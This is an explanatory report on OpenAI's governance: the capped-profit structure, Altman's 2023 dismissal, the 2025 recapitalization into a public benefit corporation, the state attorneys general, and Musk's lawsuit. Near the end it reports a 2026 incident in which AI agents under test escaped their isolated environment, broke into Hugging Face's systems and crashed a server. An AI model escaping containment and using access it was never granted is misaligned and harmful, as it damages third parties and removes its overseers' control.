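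A footnote in a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board described a 20% annual increase in the cap on Microsoft's returns from 2025, according to GeekWire's trial report. Compounded for four years, this would raise a $92 billion cap to about $191 billion. If the increase applied to the full $92 billion, it would add $18.4 billion in the first year, and OpenAI would need about $38 billion in annual profit, at Microsoft's 49% share, just to stop the unpaid amount from growing. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was around $20 billion. Microsoft's returns could take many years to reach a cap that grew this fast, and until then the nonprofit would receive none of the excess.

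In July 2019, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told colleagues that the cap was larger than 90% of public companies and that she wasn't sure it was "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". She expected Microsoft to profit mainly from selling cloud computing, which the cap did not limit. Quartz (2026) reported that Microsoft had collected about $9.5 billion in revenue from the partnership by the time of the trial.

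### Commercial pressure

OpenAI said in its 2019 announcement that it would focus on developing technology, not commercial products, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after creating safe AGI. Brockman told Fortune that July that OpenAI had no obligation to license anything and would refuse any license that conflicted with its mission.

In February 2021, while negotiating the second investment, Altman privately wrote to Microsoft that he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". Mira Murati, who then ran OpenAI's partnerships, wrote in her 2022 notes that the goal people mentioned most often was $100 million in revenue. She testified that Altman had called this target important for keeping Microsoft's investment. In January 2023 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked Altman when OpenAI would start charging for ChatGPT and told him that sooner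 was best. OpenAI introduced a $20 monthly subscription on February 1.

Investors' wishes also affected the research. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, was unimpressed by OpenAI's game-playing software and robotic hand and wanted a system that could read books and answer scientific questions. Researchers trained a larger language model partly to win his support for the 2019 deal, according to an account of Karen Hao's book on OpenAI in the business magazine 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026). After the deal, some members of the OpenAI team led by Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, thought Microsoft had received more access to the technology than Altman had told them.

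Former employees told Kahn that the first Microsoft investment had pushed OpenAI toward products and language models at the expense of other research. Language models turned out to be a very productive line of research, which weakens the case that this shift harmed the mission. Nadella testified that he and Scott had chosen OpenAI because they already found its work on language models promising. Microsoft's influence on product timing is clearer.

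### The dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023

On Friday, November 17, 2023, four of the nonprofit's directors (Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley) dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman from the board. The directors said in a statement that they dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". They named Murati, by then chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, giving her less than a day's notice. Murati called Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes before the directors told Altman.

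The directors did not need Microsoft's consent to choose a chief executive. Microsoft had no seat on the board, and the known list of Major Decisions did not include that choice.

Brockman and the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned that evening. Over the weekend Microsoft prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Microsoft estimated that matching the OpenAI employees' pay and the equity they had yet to receive would cost roughly $25 billion. Murati tried to bring Altman back, and the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. On Sunday night Nadella publicly offered to hire Altman and key members of his team.

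More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and join Altman at Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relayed a Bloomberg report. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had told Altman he was fired, also signed.

On Tuesday, November 21, Altman agreed to return under a new board of Bret Taylor, a technology executive; Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. Microsoft had no right to appoint directors of the charity that controlled the company it had invested in, but its executives helped to choose them. Altman had spent part of the day discussing candidates by text message with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. Nadella rejected one candidate, and Scott gave another a "strong no".

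The four directors legally controlled the business, but they could not make its employees stay or easily replace Microsoft's money and computing. Microsoft's offer made the employees' threat to resign much more credible, because staff could expect to leave without losing their equity. If most of them had left, the nonprofit would still have controlled OpenAI's legal entities, but the research would have continued at a company it had no authority over.

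Murati said in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if Altman hadn't returned. She had an interest in defending her part in his return, but she had also complained to the board about his management before it dismissed him.

Another explanation is the directors' own conduct. They gave the person who would run the company almost no time to prepare, didn't consult its largest investor, and gave staff little reason to accept their decision. Nadella testified that he never clearly learned why they had acted, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’*.

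Toner and McCauley testified in 2026 that Altman had withheld information from the board and sometimes lied. Board members learned of ChatGPT's 2022 release from Twitter. Altman responded that ChatGPT was a research preview of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months. Murati testified that Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*). Asked whether she thought he had been telling the truth, she said no.

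If the directors had presented this evidence to the staff and secured Murati's support first, the dismissal might have lasted. Toner criticized Murati for waiting to see how events would turn out when her own choice could decide them. The directors' poor preparation probably explains why they lost almost everyone, including Sutskever, and it made dismissing a popular chief executive close to impossible. The structure would have made this very difficult even for a better-prepared board, which would still have been asking employees to risk their equity while a wealthy partner offered to replace it.

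### What the structure solved and what it left in conflict

The capped-profit form solved the nonprofit's financing problem. OpenAI could now sell a share of its future profits, and by 2023 Microsoft alone had committed almost 100 times what all donors had given from 2016 to 2020. OpenAI could also offer recruits its own equity.

The investors' agreement also gave the board strong legal protection if it chose safety over revenue. But delaying a model could have reduced the value of employees' equity and made it harder to raise the next investment. The directors needed the cooperation of people who had agreed in writing to put the mission first but stood to gain financially from growth.

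The nonprofit's claim to the excess profits was a weak counterweight. It would pay out only after enormous commercial success, and OpenAI could bargain it away. When the company needed cash, it could offer new investors a higher cap, or one that grew, which would eventually leave less for the charity. The directors without a financial stake were supposed to guard against this, but they depended on Altman for much of what they knew about the business, and the nonprofit had few resources of its own to check that information. Nadella said at the trial that he wasn't aware of the nonprofit having any full-time employees before March 2026.

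The case for the cap also depended on a forecast that one AGI effort might dominate. In a May 2025 statement quoted in Not For Private Gain, OpenAI said the structure had made sense when that looked possible, but not in a world with many strong AGI companies. If a single developer captured most of the value of AGI, returns above the caps could be vast. With several competitors, such returns were less likely, and investors could invest in a rival that had no cap.

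The nonprofit's board could not end the capped-profit arrangement alone. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that his company had "zero voting rights" but that converting the for-profit business into a public benefit corporation required its approval. Microsoft could therefore veto the terms for removing the cap, which limited its own returns. It used that position in the negotiations that led investors to exchange their capped claims for shares in October 2025.

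## How officials, investors and a lawsuit shaped OpenAI's conversion

OpenAI completed its recapitalization in October 2025, a little over a year after the first news of a conversion in autumn 2024. Investors wanted the change, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could oppose it, and Musk was already suing.

### Investments that depended on conversion

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and by January 2025 it was reportedly seeking more at $340 billion. SoftBank, a Japanese technology group, then invested $30 billion. *What OpenAI told California's Attorney General* (Lovely, 2025) reported that SoftBank could take back $10 billion of this if the restructuring did not go ahead, and that investors overall had demanded the right to reclaim tens of billions of dollars if OpenAI missed tight deadlines.

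SoftBank's condition made a failed conversion more damaging for OpenAI, which could lose a third of SoftBank's money as well as having to keep its existing structure. OpenAI could then argue that blocking the plan would hurt the business the charity owned, although OpenAI itself had agreed to the penalty.

Investors had reportedly balked at the nonprofit's control since the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general in May 2025 that many potential investors had declined to join recent rounds because of the structure. Lovely thought this contradicted Bloomberg's report that investors had offered more money than OpenAI wanted in October 2024. Both could be true, because some investors may decline a round even when others offer more than enough. But if Bloomberg's report was right, the structure had not yet stopped OpenAI from raising the money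 it wanted.

### The plan of December 2024

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI (2024) published the plan its board was considering. The for-profit business would become a Delaware PBC with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public benefit, and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would receive shares at a value set by independent financial advisers, hire its own staff, and pursue charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the nonprofit would have had no more power over the business than any other minority shareholder.

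OpenAI wanted to convert mainly to raise more money. In 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. By 2024, major companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI wrote that investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also said that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission, and that the nonprofit could not easily do more than control the business.

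The need for money explains the ordinary shares and the end of the profit caps. It doesn't explain why the nonprofit had to give up control, since investors also buy shares in companies whose founders keep control through stock with extra votes. The objection about the board comes closer to explaining this, because a PBC would give investors directors with a legal duty to consider their interests.

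Investors also stood to gain from AGI, which the existing licenses excluded. Fortune (2024) predicted that this exclusion would change along with the limits on returns.

Critics also questioned the price. The Financial Times reported in January 2025 that the nonprofit might get a stake worth about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain calculated that this was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. In exchange, the nonprofit would give up its control and its claim to all profits above the caps.

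In February Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, more than three times the reported $30 billion. OpenAI called the offer a "sham bid" and included it in a counterclaim accusing Musk of harassment, which a judge allowed to proceed that August, according to Reuters' *Musk's bid to dismiss OpenAI's harassment claims denied in court* (2025). Whether or not the offer was sincere, it made $30 billion harder to defend as a fair price.

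### What the attorneys general could block

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on October 9, 2024, in response to news reports that OpenAI intended to convert. OpenAI published its plan eleven weeks later. Her office hired independent lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the transaction. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, she wanted to know whether investors' financial interests would dilute the safety mission and whether the nonprofit would keep control. She also examined whether the nonprofit would be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology.

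California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own review and coordinated with her. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out his authority under a state law that covers out-of-state charities if they do business or hold assets in California.

The two officials had a say because one party to the deal was a charity. Either could ask a court to stop the deal if it violated the charity's purpose or gave the charity too little in return.

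The December plan would also have reduced the officials' authority over the business, which they held only through the nonprofit's control of it, so a mistake would have been hard to correct later. In April 2025, critics of the plan told Jennings and Bonta in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* that they could protect OpenAI's charitable purpose before the conversion but not after it.

### The critics' case and OpenAI's answers

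Former employees were among the first to object. Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's work on AI policy, saw "red flags", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). OpenAI had not explained how it would divide voting rights, and Brundage feared that a well-funded nonprofit would give the PBC too much freedom to become a normal company. In April 2025, twelve former employees told the court hearing Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit roots. A coalition of more than 50 California charities and community groups also wrote to Bonta that month.

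Not For Private Gain made the most detailed legal case. In an open letter, the group asked why safeguards that Altman had described to Congress as important in 2023 had become obstacles a year later. These safeguards included the profit caps and the rule that the mission came before profit. The group was most concerned that enforcement would pass from the attorneys general to stockholders, who might profit if the business neglected the mission. Lovely reported that legal scholars could not find any case of someone enforcing a Delaware PBC's public benefit.

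OpenAI first responded by promising a stronger charity. In April it appointed advisers for its nonprofit, at a time when it needed support for the plan (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI taps high-profile advisors for its nonprofit*). This did not answer the legal objection, because advice on charitable giving would not give the nonprofit any power over how OpenAI developed AI.

OpenAI's lawyers replied to the California coalition in a 13-page letter to Bonta dated May 15, naming Musk nearly 20 times. They wrote that OpenAI's strongest detractors, including Musk, stood to profit if it failed, and that the legal arguments against the plan echoed those of OpenAI's competitors. Not For Private Gain said that none of its signatories worked for a competitor and that it had taken no money from one. Musk's motives had no bearing on whether the nonprofit would lose its powers.

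The lawyers also criticized the coalition for saying that OpenAI proposed to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. That criticism was unfair, because OpenAI's published plan did propose this when the coalition wrote on April 9.

The lawyers' claims about the events of November 2023 were more disputed. The coalition had suggested that employees backed Altman because of their financial stakes, and the lawyers said there was "zero support" for this. A former employee who had signed the letter supporting Altman told Lovely otherwise. OpenAI was then arranging for staff to sell shares, and people had millions of dollars at risk. But the former employee also said that many signed because they thought the company would collapse if they didn't.

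### The reversal of May 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The business would still become a PBC, but the nonprofit would choose its directors and own a large stake. Taylor, the board's chair, said the directors decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both attorneys general (OpenAI, 2025). Jennings's office later credited the decision to "engagement and prompting" by her and Bonta.

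The new plan kept the financial changes from the December plan, giving everyone ordinary stock and removing the profit caps. Altman told reporters that a "fully normal company" might find it easier to raise money, but that the new plan was "well over the bar of what we need to be able to fundraise" (O'Brien and Beaty, 2025, *OpenAI’s CEO just ditched a months-long effort to abandon non-profit control*). OpenAI could therefore raise the capital it said it needed without ending the nonprofit's control, which it had proposed doing only months earlier.

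Taylor described the new plan as "extremely close" to the existing structure, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*, but it would change the nonprofit's legal role. The nonprofit had managed the business under an agreement that put the mission first. Under the new plan, it would elect directors who had a PBC's balancing duty. It could replace those directors, but could not use that power to change the duties they owed while in office. Taylor also expected the same people to sit on both boards at first, so the nonprofit's directors would be supervising themselves.

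Not For Private Gain sent the attorneys general a second letter on May 12. It proposed that the PBC's certificate of incorporation give the mission legal priority over profit and that the nonprofit be able to remove the PBC's directors as well as appoint them. OpenAI's lawyers confirmed the removal power three days later. OpenAI accepted a version of the priority clause in October, but it covers only safety and security decisions.

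OpenAI gave California formal notice of the transaction on October 10 and 13. Bonta's office signed its agreement on October 27, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object. Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions in the two officials' agreements with OpenAI.

Neither official endorsed the deal. Bonta promised not to object, provided OpenAI had supplied all the material facts and the terms were financially "fair or reasonable" to the nonprofit. He reserved all his other rights. OpenAI must give his office 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change in the PBC's mission or control.

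The agreement with California also contains a good deal about jobs. It describes OpenAI as bringing the state more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit, and its first listed commitment is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters there. An attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's charities, but also the state itself, which has an interest in keeping a large employer. That interest gave OpenAI something to offer that was unrelated to its mission, though it is not clear how much this weakened Bonta's bargaining position.

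Some critics remained opposed. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Altman in 2023, but the dismissal lasted only five days, which supports Weissman's doubts about what the nonprofit can do in practice.

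### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's lawsuits gave the courts a separate way to stop the conversion. He first sued in a California state court in February 2024 and then brought a federal case, *Musk v. Altman*, on August 5, 2024. He claimed that the defendants had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves with his $38 million in donations, and that Microsoft had helped. According to Fortune, he sought $150 billion in damages for a charitable trust and asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure.

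In November 2024 Musk also asked for an order blocking the conversion while the case continued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called his claim of irreparable harm a stretch, and no such order delayed the recapitalization.

#### Who could sue over the mission

Donors ordinarily cannot enforce a charity's purpose, but California's attorney general can authorize a private person, called a relator, to sue on the state's behalf. Musk and Zilis applied for relator status, and Bonta's office turned them down in April 2025. OpenAI informed the court of the denial in its *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025).

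Musk had to rely on his own donations instead. He said he had given the money for a specific charitable purpose, on the terms that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI answered that the donations came without conditions. In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers found the evidence unclear but let the claim go to trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk's theory was much narrower than the attorneys general's authority because it rested on promises about one donor's money, and a donor who had attached no terms could not have used it.

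#### Why Musk lost

The trial began with jury selection on April 27, 2026. Jurors heard three weeks of evidence about OpenAI's founding, Altman's dismissal and Brockman's private journal. On May 18 the nine jurors unanimously found, in less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. They answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

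Plaintiffs had three years to file a claim for breach of charitable trust. For the first count, OpenAI had to show that any harm occurred before August 5, 2021, three years before the federal filing. The cutoff dates for the other two counts were August 5, 2022, and November 14, 2021, according to The American Bazaar.

OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had created the for-profit company openly in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was completed, or that he learned of it, only with Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. The caps formally remained until 2025, which weakened his timeline. Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to end the case over timing because the two sides disputed the facts. After the verdict, she said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury.

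OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called the decision substantive and said the jurors had found that Musk's stories were "not facts". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, called it technical. Savitt was partly right, because the jurors had to judge when any harm occurred and what Musk knew. But they answered only the questions about timing, so they did not find Musk's wider account false. The court never decided whether his gifts had created a trust or whether OpenAI had breached it.

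The verdict did not approve the 2025 conversion. Bonta's agreement leaves all other litigation unaffected, so his decision not to object to the conversion did not settle Musk's claims.

On the day of the verdict, Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, DW reported. In July 2026 she issued an order that could let the court consider Musk's antitrust claims against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Swift and Wilts's *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (2026). Those claims concern competition rather than the charity's purpose.

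### Which pressure changed which term

| Term | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome | Most likely source of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | No caps | No caps | Investors |
| Choice of the PBC's directors | Nonprofit has only a minority shareholder's vote | Nonprofit appoints them | Attorneys general |
| Safety decisions | Directors balance the mission with other interests | Directors consider only the mission | Attorneys general, after critics proposed a broader rule |
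| Nonprofit's stake | Reportedly 9% to 19% | 26% | Unclear |
| Headquarters | Not mentioned | Stay in California | California's attorney general |

Investors got the financial terms they wanted, and efforts to keep the profit caps failed. Investors seem to have cared less about who appointed the directors. After the May reversal, SoftBank's finance chief said "nothing has really changed" from the company's perspective, although SoftBank could take back $10 billion if the restructuring failed.

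The attorneys general probably had the most influence on OpenAI's decision to keep the nonprofit in control, since both OpenAI and Jennings's office credited their discussions. OpenAI may also have wanted protection from a takeover. In February 2025, after Musk's bid, the Financial Times reported that it was considering special voting powers for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. Not For Private Gain noted that if the nonprofit's directors were loyal mainly to the PBC, their power to appoint the PBC's board would mainly protect them from large shareholders. OpenAI's leaders therefore gave up less than it seemed by leaving that power with the nonprofit.

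The safety rule is stronger evidence of outside influence because it restricts the PBC's directors in a way that neither investors nor a takeover defense required. The attorneys general made it a condition of not objecting to the conversion. The critics could not impose the rule, but they gave legal arguments and a draft remedy to officials who could, and the officials adopted part of the remedy.

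The nonprofit's larger stake is harder to explain, and the $30 billion figure came only from a press report. Jennings had hired Moelis partly to examine whether the price was fair, Musk had publicly offered much more, and OpenAI's own advisers were also valuing the stake. Taylor wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes after its talks with the attorneys general, but any of these influences could have raised the stake.

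Musk's lawsuit did not directly change any term. On May 1, 2025, four days before OpenAI reversed its plan, Gonzalez Rogers allowed some of his claims to proceed, which may have added to the pressure. Neither OpenAI nor Jennings credited the lawsuit, though both had reasons not to.

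## What OpenAI's 2025 recapitalization created

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's investors and employees exchanged their capped claims for shares in a new Delaware public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group PBC. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, gave up its claim to profits above the caps and its direct management of the business. In return, it received about a quarter of the shares and the right to choose the company's directors.

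### Who owns the shares

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. At a valuation of about $500 billion, the Foundation's stake was worth $130 billion and Microsoft's $135 billion. Altman reportedly took no shares, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

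Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft lost its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing but kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032. That access now includes AGI models, which Microsoft's earlier license excluded. An independent panel will verify any claim that OpenAI has reached AGI.

OpenAI describes all the holders as owning the same type of stock, with no limit on its growth. But the certificate of incorporation authorizes about 17.9 billion common shares and 5.5 billion preferred shares in several series, according to *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation*. Owners of preferred stock are often paid first if a company is sold for a low price, so the holders' rights may differ in such a sale.

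New investment has probably reduced the Foundation's percentage since then. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, which included the new money. If all of it bought new shares, Not For Private Gain (2026) calculated, the Foundation's stake fell to:

26% × (852 − 122) / 852 = 22.3%

The Foundation's smaller stake was worth more, about $190 billion, because the company's value had risen. Such dilution reduces its economic rights but not its power to appoint directors, which comes from separate stock.

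The Foundation's tax filing for 2025 lists $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares. The New York Times, which obtained the filing, reported that the $167 billion total made the Foundation the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The Foundation had started 2025 with about $14 million.

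### The warrant

The rights to further shares are probably the Foundation's warrant, a contractual right to buy shares at a set price. The warrant has value if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years, and the further the price exceeds that threshold, the more shares the Foundation receives. If the number of shares never changed, a tenfold rise from the closing price would make the company worth about $5 trillion. Because OpenAI keeps issuing shares, the company would have to be worth more than that.

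OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the Foundation could receive under the warrant. If the $26.8 billion in the tax filing is an estimate of the warrant's value, the warrant added about 19% to the value of the Foundation's equity.

Not For Private Gain warned that the tenfold threshold could tempt the Foundation to favor speed when the public needed caution. The old structure had a similar flaw, because the nonprofit's claim to excess profits also paid out only after enormous success. But the nonprofit then had little to lose in the short run. The Foundation now owns well over $100 billion in ordinary shares, which could lose value immediately if it delayed an important model.

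### Capped claims compared with ordinary shares

A simple model shows when the exchange helped the nonprofit. Let C be the total that investors and employees could receive under their caps, and let V be the company's total value. Under the old rule the nonprofit received nothing until V reached C, and V − C after that. Under the new rule it has 0.26V. The two are equal when:

V − C = 0.26V, so V = C / 0.74

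If C is $1 trillion, the break-even value is about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit does better with ordinary shares than it would have with the caps only if the company is worth less than that.

| Company's value | Nonprofit's share under the caps | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $260 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | $350 billion | $350 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
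| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The $1 trillion figure is an assumption, since OpenAI never published its caps. The model also leaves out the warrant, later dilution and the nonprofit's direct stake before 2025, which was reportedly about 2%.

A lower C would make the exchange look worse. If C was $370 billion, the break-even value was $500 billion, OpenAI's valuation at closing. Microsoft's cap alone was about $92 billion and may have been growing by 20% a year, but the other investors' caps are mostly unknown, so it is unclear whether C was above or below $370 billion.

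Uncertainty about OpenAI's future also favors the old claim. Suppose OpenAI has a 90% chance of ending up worth $200 billion and a 10% chance of ending up worth $10 trillion, with C still at $1 trillion. Its average value is then $1.18 trillion, below the break-even point. On average, a 26% stake would be worth $307 billion and the old claim $900 billion, because the old claim would pay $9 trillion in the 10% case and nothing otherwise.

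The nonprofit therefore gave up a great deal if OpenAI had even a modest chance of the enormous success for which it had created the caps. Transformer reported an argument by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read blog on AI, that a deal at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. He wrote that the nonprofit was selling its claim on a future in which AGI goes well, and "shouldn't sell it cheap". OpenAI's answer was the warrant, which would pay out in such a future. Because the warrant's terms are not public, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the lost claim it replaces.

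### How the Foundation controls the company

The Foundation holds Class N common stock, which gives it the sole power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and lets it remove them at any time. It would keep both powers even if it sold all its ordinary shares.

Stockholders other than the Foundation also have a limited power to remove directors. Not For Private Gain found in the certificate that a two-thirds vote of the stockholders can remove a director, though the other stockholders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would have taken about 90% of everyone else's shares at the closing percentages. The others could not have done it without Microsoft, because they held only 47% of all shares. Stockholders can thus remove a director who seems too devoted to the mission, but the Foundation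 chooses the replacement.

Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, OpenAI Group also needs the Foundation's written approval to:

- change its mission or its corporate governance guidelines
- sell the company or a material part of its assets
- issue more Class N stock or, with an exception for some Class B shares, create other stock that votes on directors
- change its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock.

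These protections last only while the Foundation holds its Class N stock, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock. Directors who surrendered control for too little in return could be sued for breaching their duties to the charity.

### Two boards with mostly the same directors

When the recapitalization closed, the Foundation's board had eight members, and all but Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, also sat on OpenAI Group's board. OpenAI said the overlap would avoid "fragmented governance" and help the mission and the business advance together.

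The overlap also weakens the Foundation's main power, because directors who put the company first are unlikely to dismiss themselves for doing so. The attorneys general responded by requiring annual training on the two sets of duties. OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers give the training.

The attorneys general also required the Foundation to appoint, within a year, a second director who would sit only on its board. In July 2026 OpenAI instead added David Vélez, who leads Nubank, and Robin Vince, who leads BNY, to the boards of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group. Both financial companies are OpenAI customers. On September 9, about six weeks before the deadline, the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who had led OpenAI's research on aligning AI with human interests until 2021. Christiano also joined the safety committee and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI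 Group's board, according to the OpenAI Foundation.

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still sit on the company's board as well. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of OpenAI's first year under the agreements, called the appointment the bare minimum. That is fair about the number of separate directors, but the choice of person was better than the minimum. Not For Private Gain had asked in 2025 for a new director with expertise in overseeing safety, and the terms would have let OpenAI move an existing director off the company's board instead.

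A majority of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, but its board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only director who works for the company, but *Not For Private Gain* counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market among the ten on the Foundation's board before Christiano joined. Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, a company that builds chatbots with OpenAI's models. D'Angelo runs Quora, whose chatbot service is a major customer. *OpenAI Report Card* adds that OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras about two months after the recapitalization, when Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned Cerebras shares. These ties don't prove that any director would neglect safety, but they mean that several directors could profit from OpenAI's growth even if they owned none of its stock.

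### The rule on safety and security

OpenAI Group's directors have the ordinary PBC duty to balance the mission with stockholders' and others' interests, except on safety and security, where the certificate requires them to consider only the mission and forbids them to consider stockholders' financial interests. Unlike the directors of an ordinary PBC, they could not count the cost to stockholders of delaying a dangerous model as a reason to release it. They could still release it if they honestly believed that doing so would benefit humanity.

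OpenAI has not published what it counts as a safety or security decision. Releasing a model clearly qualifies, but lobbying against a safety law might not. The group Not For Private Gain regretted that the rule did not explicitly cover such lobbying, and in 2026 it asked whether the safety committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, including by halting a model's release, even when the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the company gives the committee an approval right over actions that affect safety. Neither the contract nor the September 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority is public.

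Kolter testified in May 2026, during Musk's trial, that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information. He said the company had not resisted. OpenAI has not disclosed when or why the committee asked for the delays, so some may predate the recapitalization.

A more serious test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructed the preceding weeks from OpenAI's reports. On June 27, staff linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed the tests three days later.

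The committee's power to halt a release did not help in this incident, because unreleased OpenAI models caused the harm. The committee also has authority over model development, but it can act only on what it knows, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warning signs. California's attorney general is investigating the incident, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

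The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff. The Foundation hired its first full-time employees only in March 2026, mostly for grants and general operations. OpenAI Group must give the Foundation reasonable access to staff, research and models without charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree. However, any employees the Foundation borrowed this way would be checking the company that pays them.

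### Who can enforce the terms

The California agreement is a contract between the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. OpenAI Group, the company the Foundation controls, is not a party to it. If the company broke a term, the attorney general would probably have to act against the Foundation, which would have to use its control to make the company comply. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and the contract sets no fixed penalties. It ends only if both parties consent in writing.

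In Delaware, Jennings obtained a list of commitments before issuing a statement of no objection. The terms the Delaware Department of Justice described are largely the same as California's. Jennings also keeps her ordinary authority over the Foundation, which is a Delaware nonprofit.

| Term | Who can enforce it | How it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation appoints and removes directors | Foundation; attorneys general, through the Foundation | Foundation's board consents, after 21 days' notice to California |
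| Directors consider only the mission on safety and security | Foundation, by replacing directors; attorneys general, through the Foundation | Company amends its certificate with the Foundation's approval; California could argue that this breaks the agreement |
| Safety committee's approval right | Foundation, under its contract with the company | Foundation and company amend the contract; California receives any material amendment |
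| Free staff, research and technology for the Foundation | Foundation, under its contract with the company | Contract ends only with the Foundation's written consent |
| Annual public report on the mission | Attorneys general | Foundation and California's attorney general agree in writing, at least for California's version |
| Headquarters in California | California's attorney general | Foundation gives 21 days' notice; directors may move if their duties require it |

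The 21 days' notice gives the attorney general time to investigate, with experts paid by the Foundation, and to go to court, but it does not give the attorney general a veto. In practice, most of the terms depend first on the Foundation's directors and then on two public offices, whose future holders may take less interest in them.

Users, employees and the general public cannot sue under the California agreement, and stockholders who sue the directors are more likely to want higher profits than greater caution.

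OpenAI Group must publish the OpenAI Charter and use its principles to carry out the mission. Those principles include a promise to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. But the promise does not appear in the company's certificate, so Not For Private Gain concluded that it does not legally bind the company.

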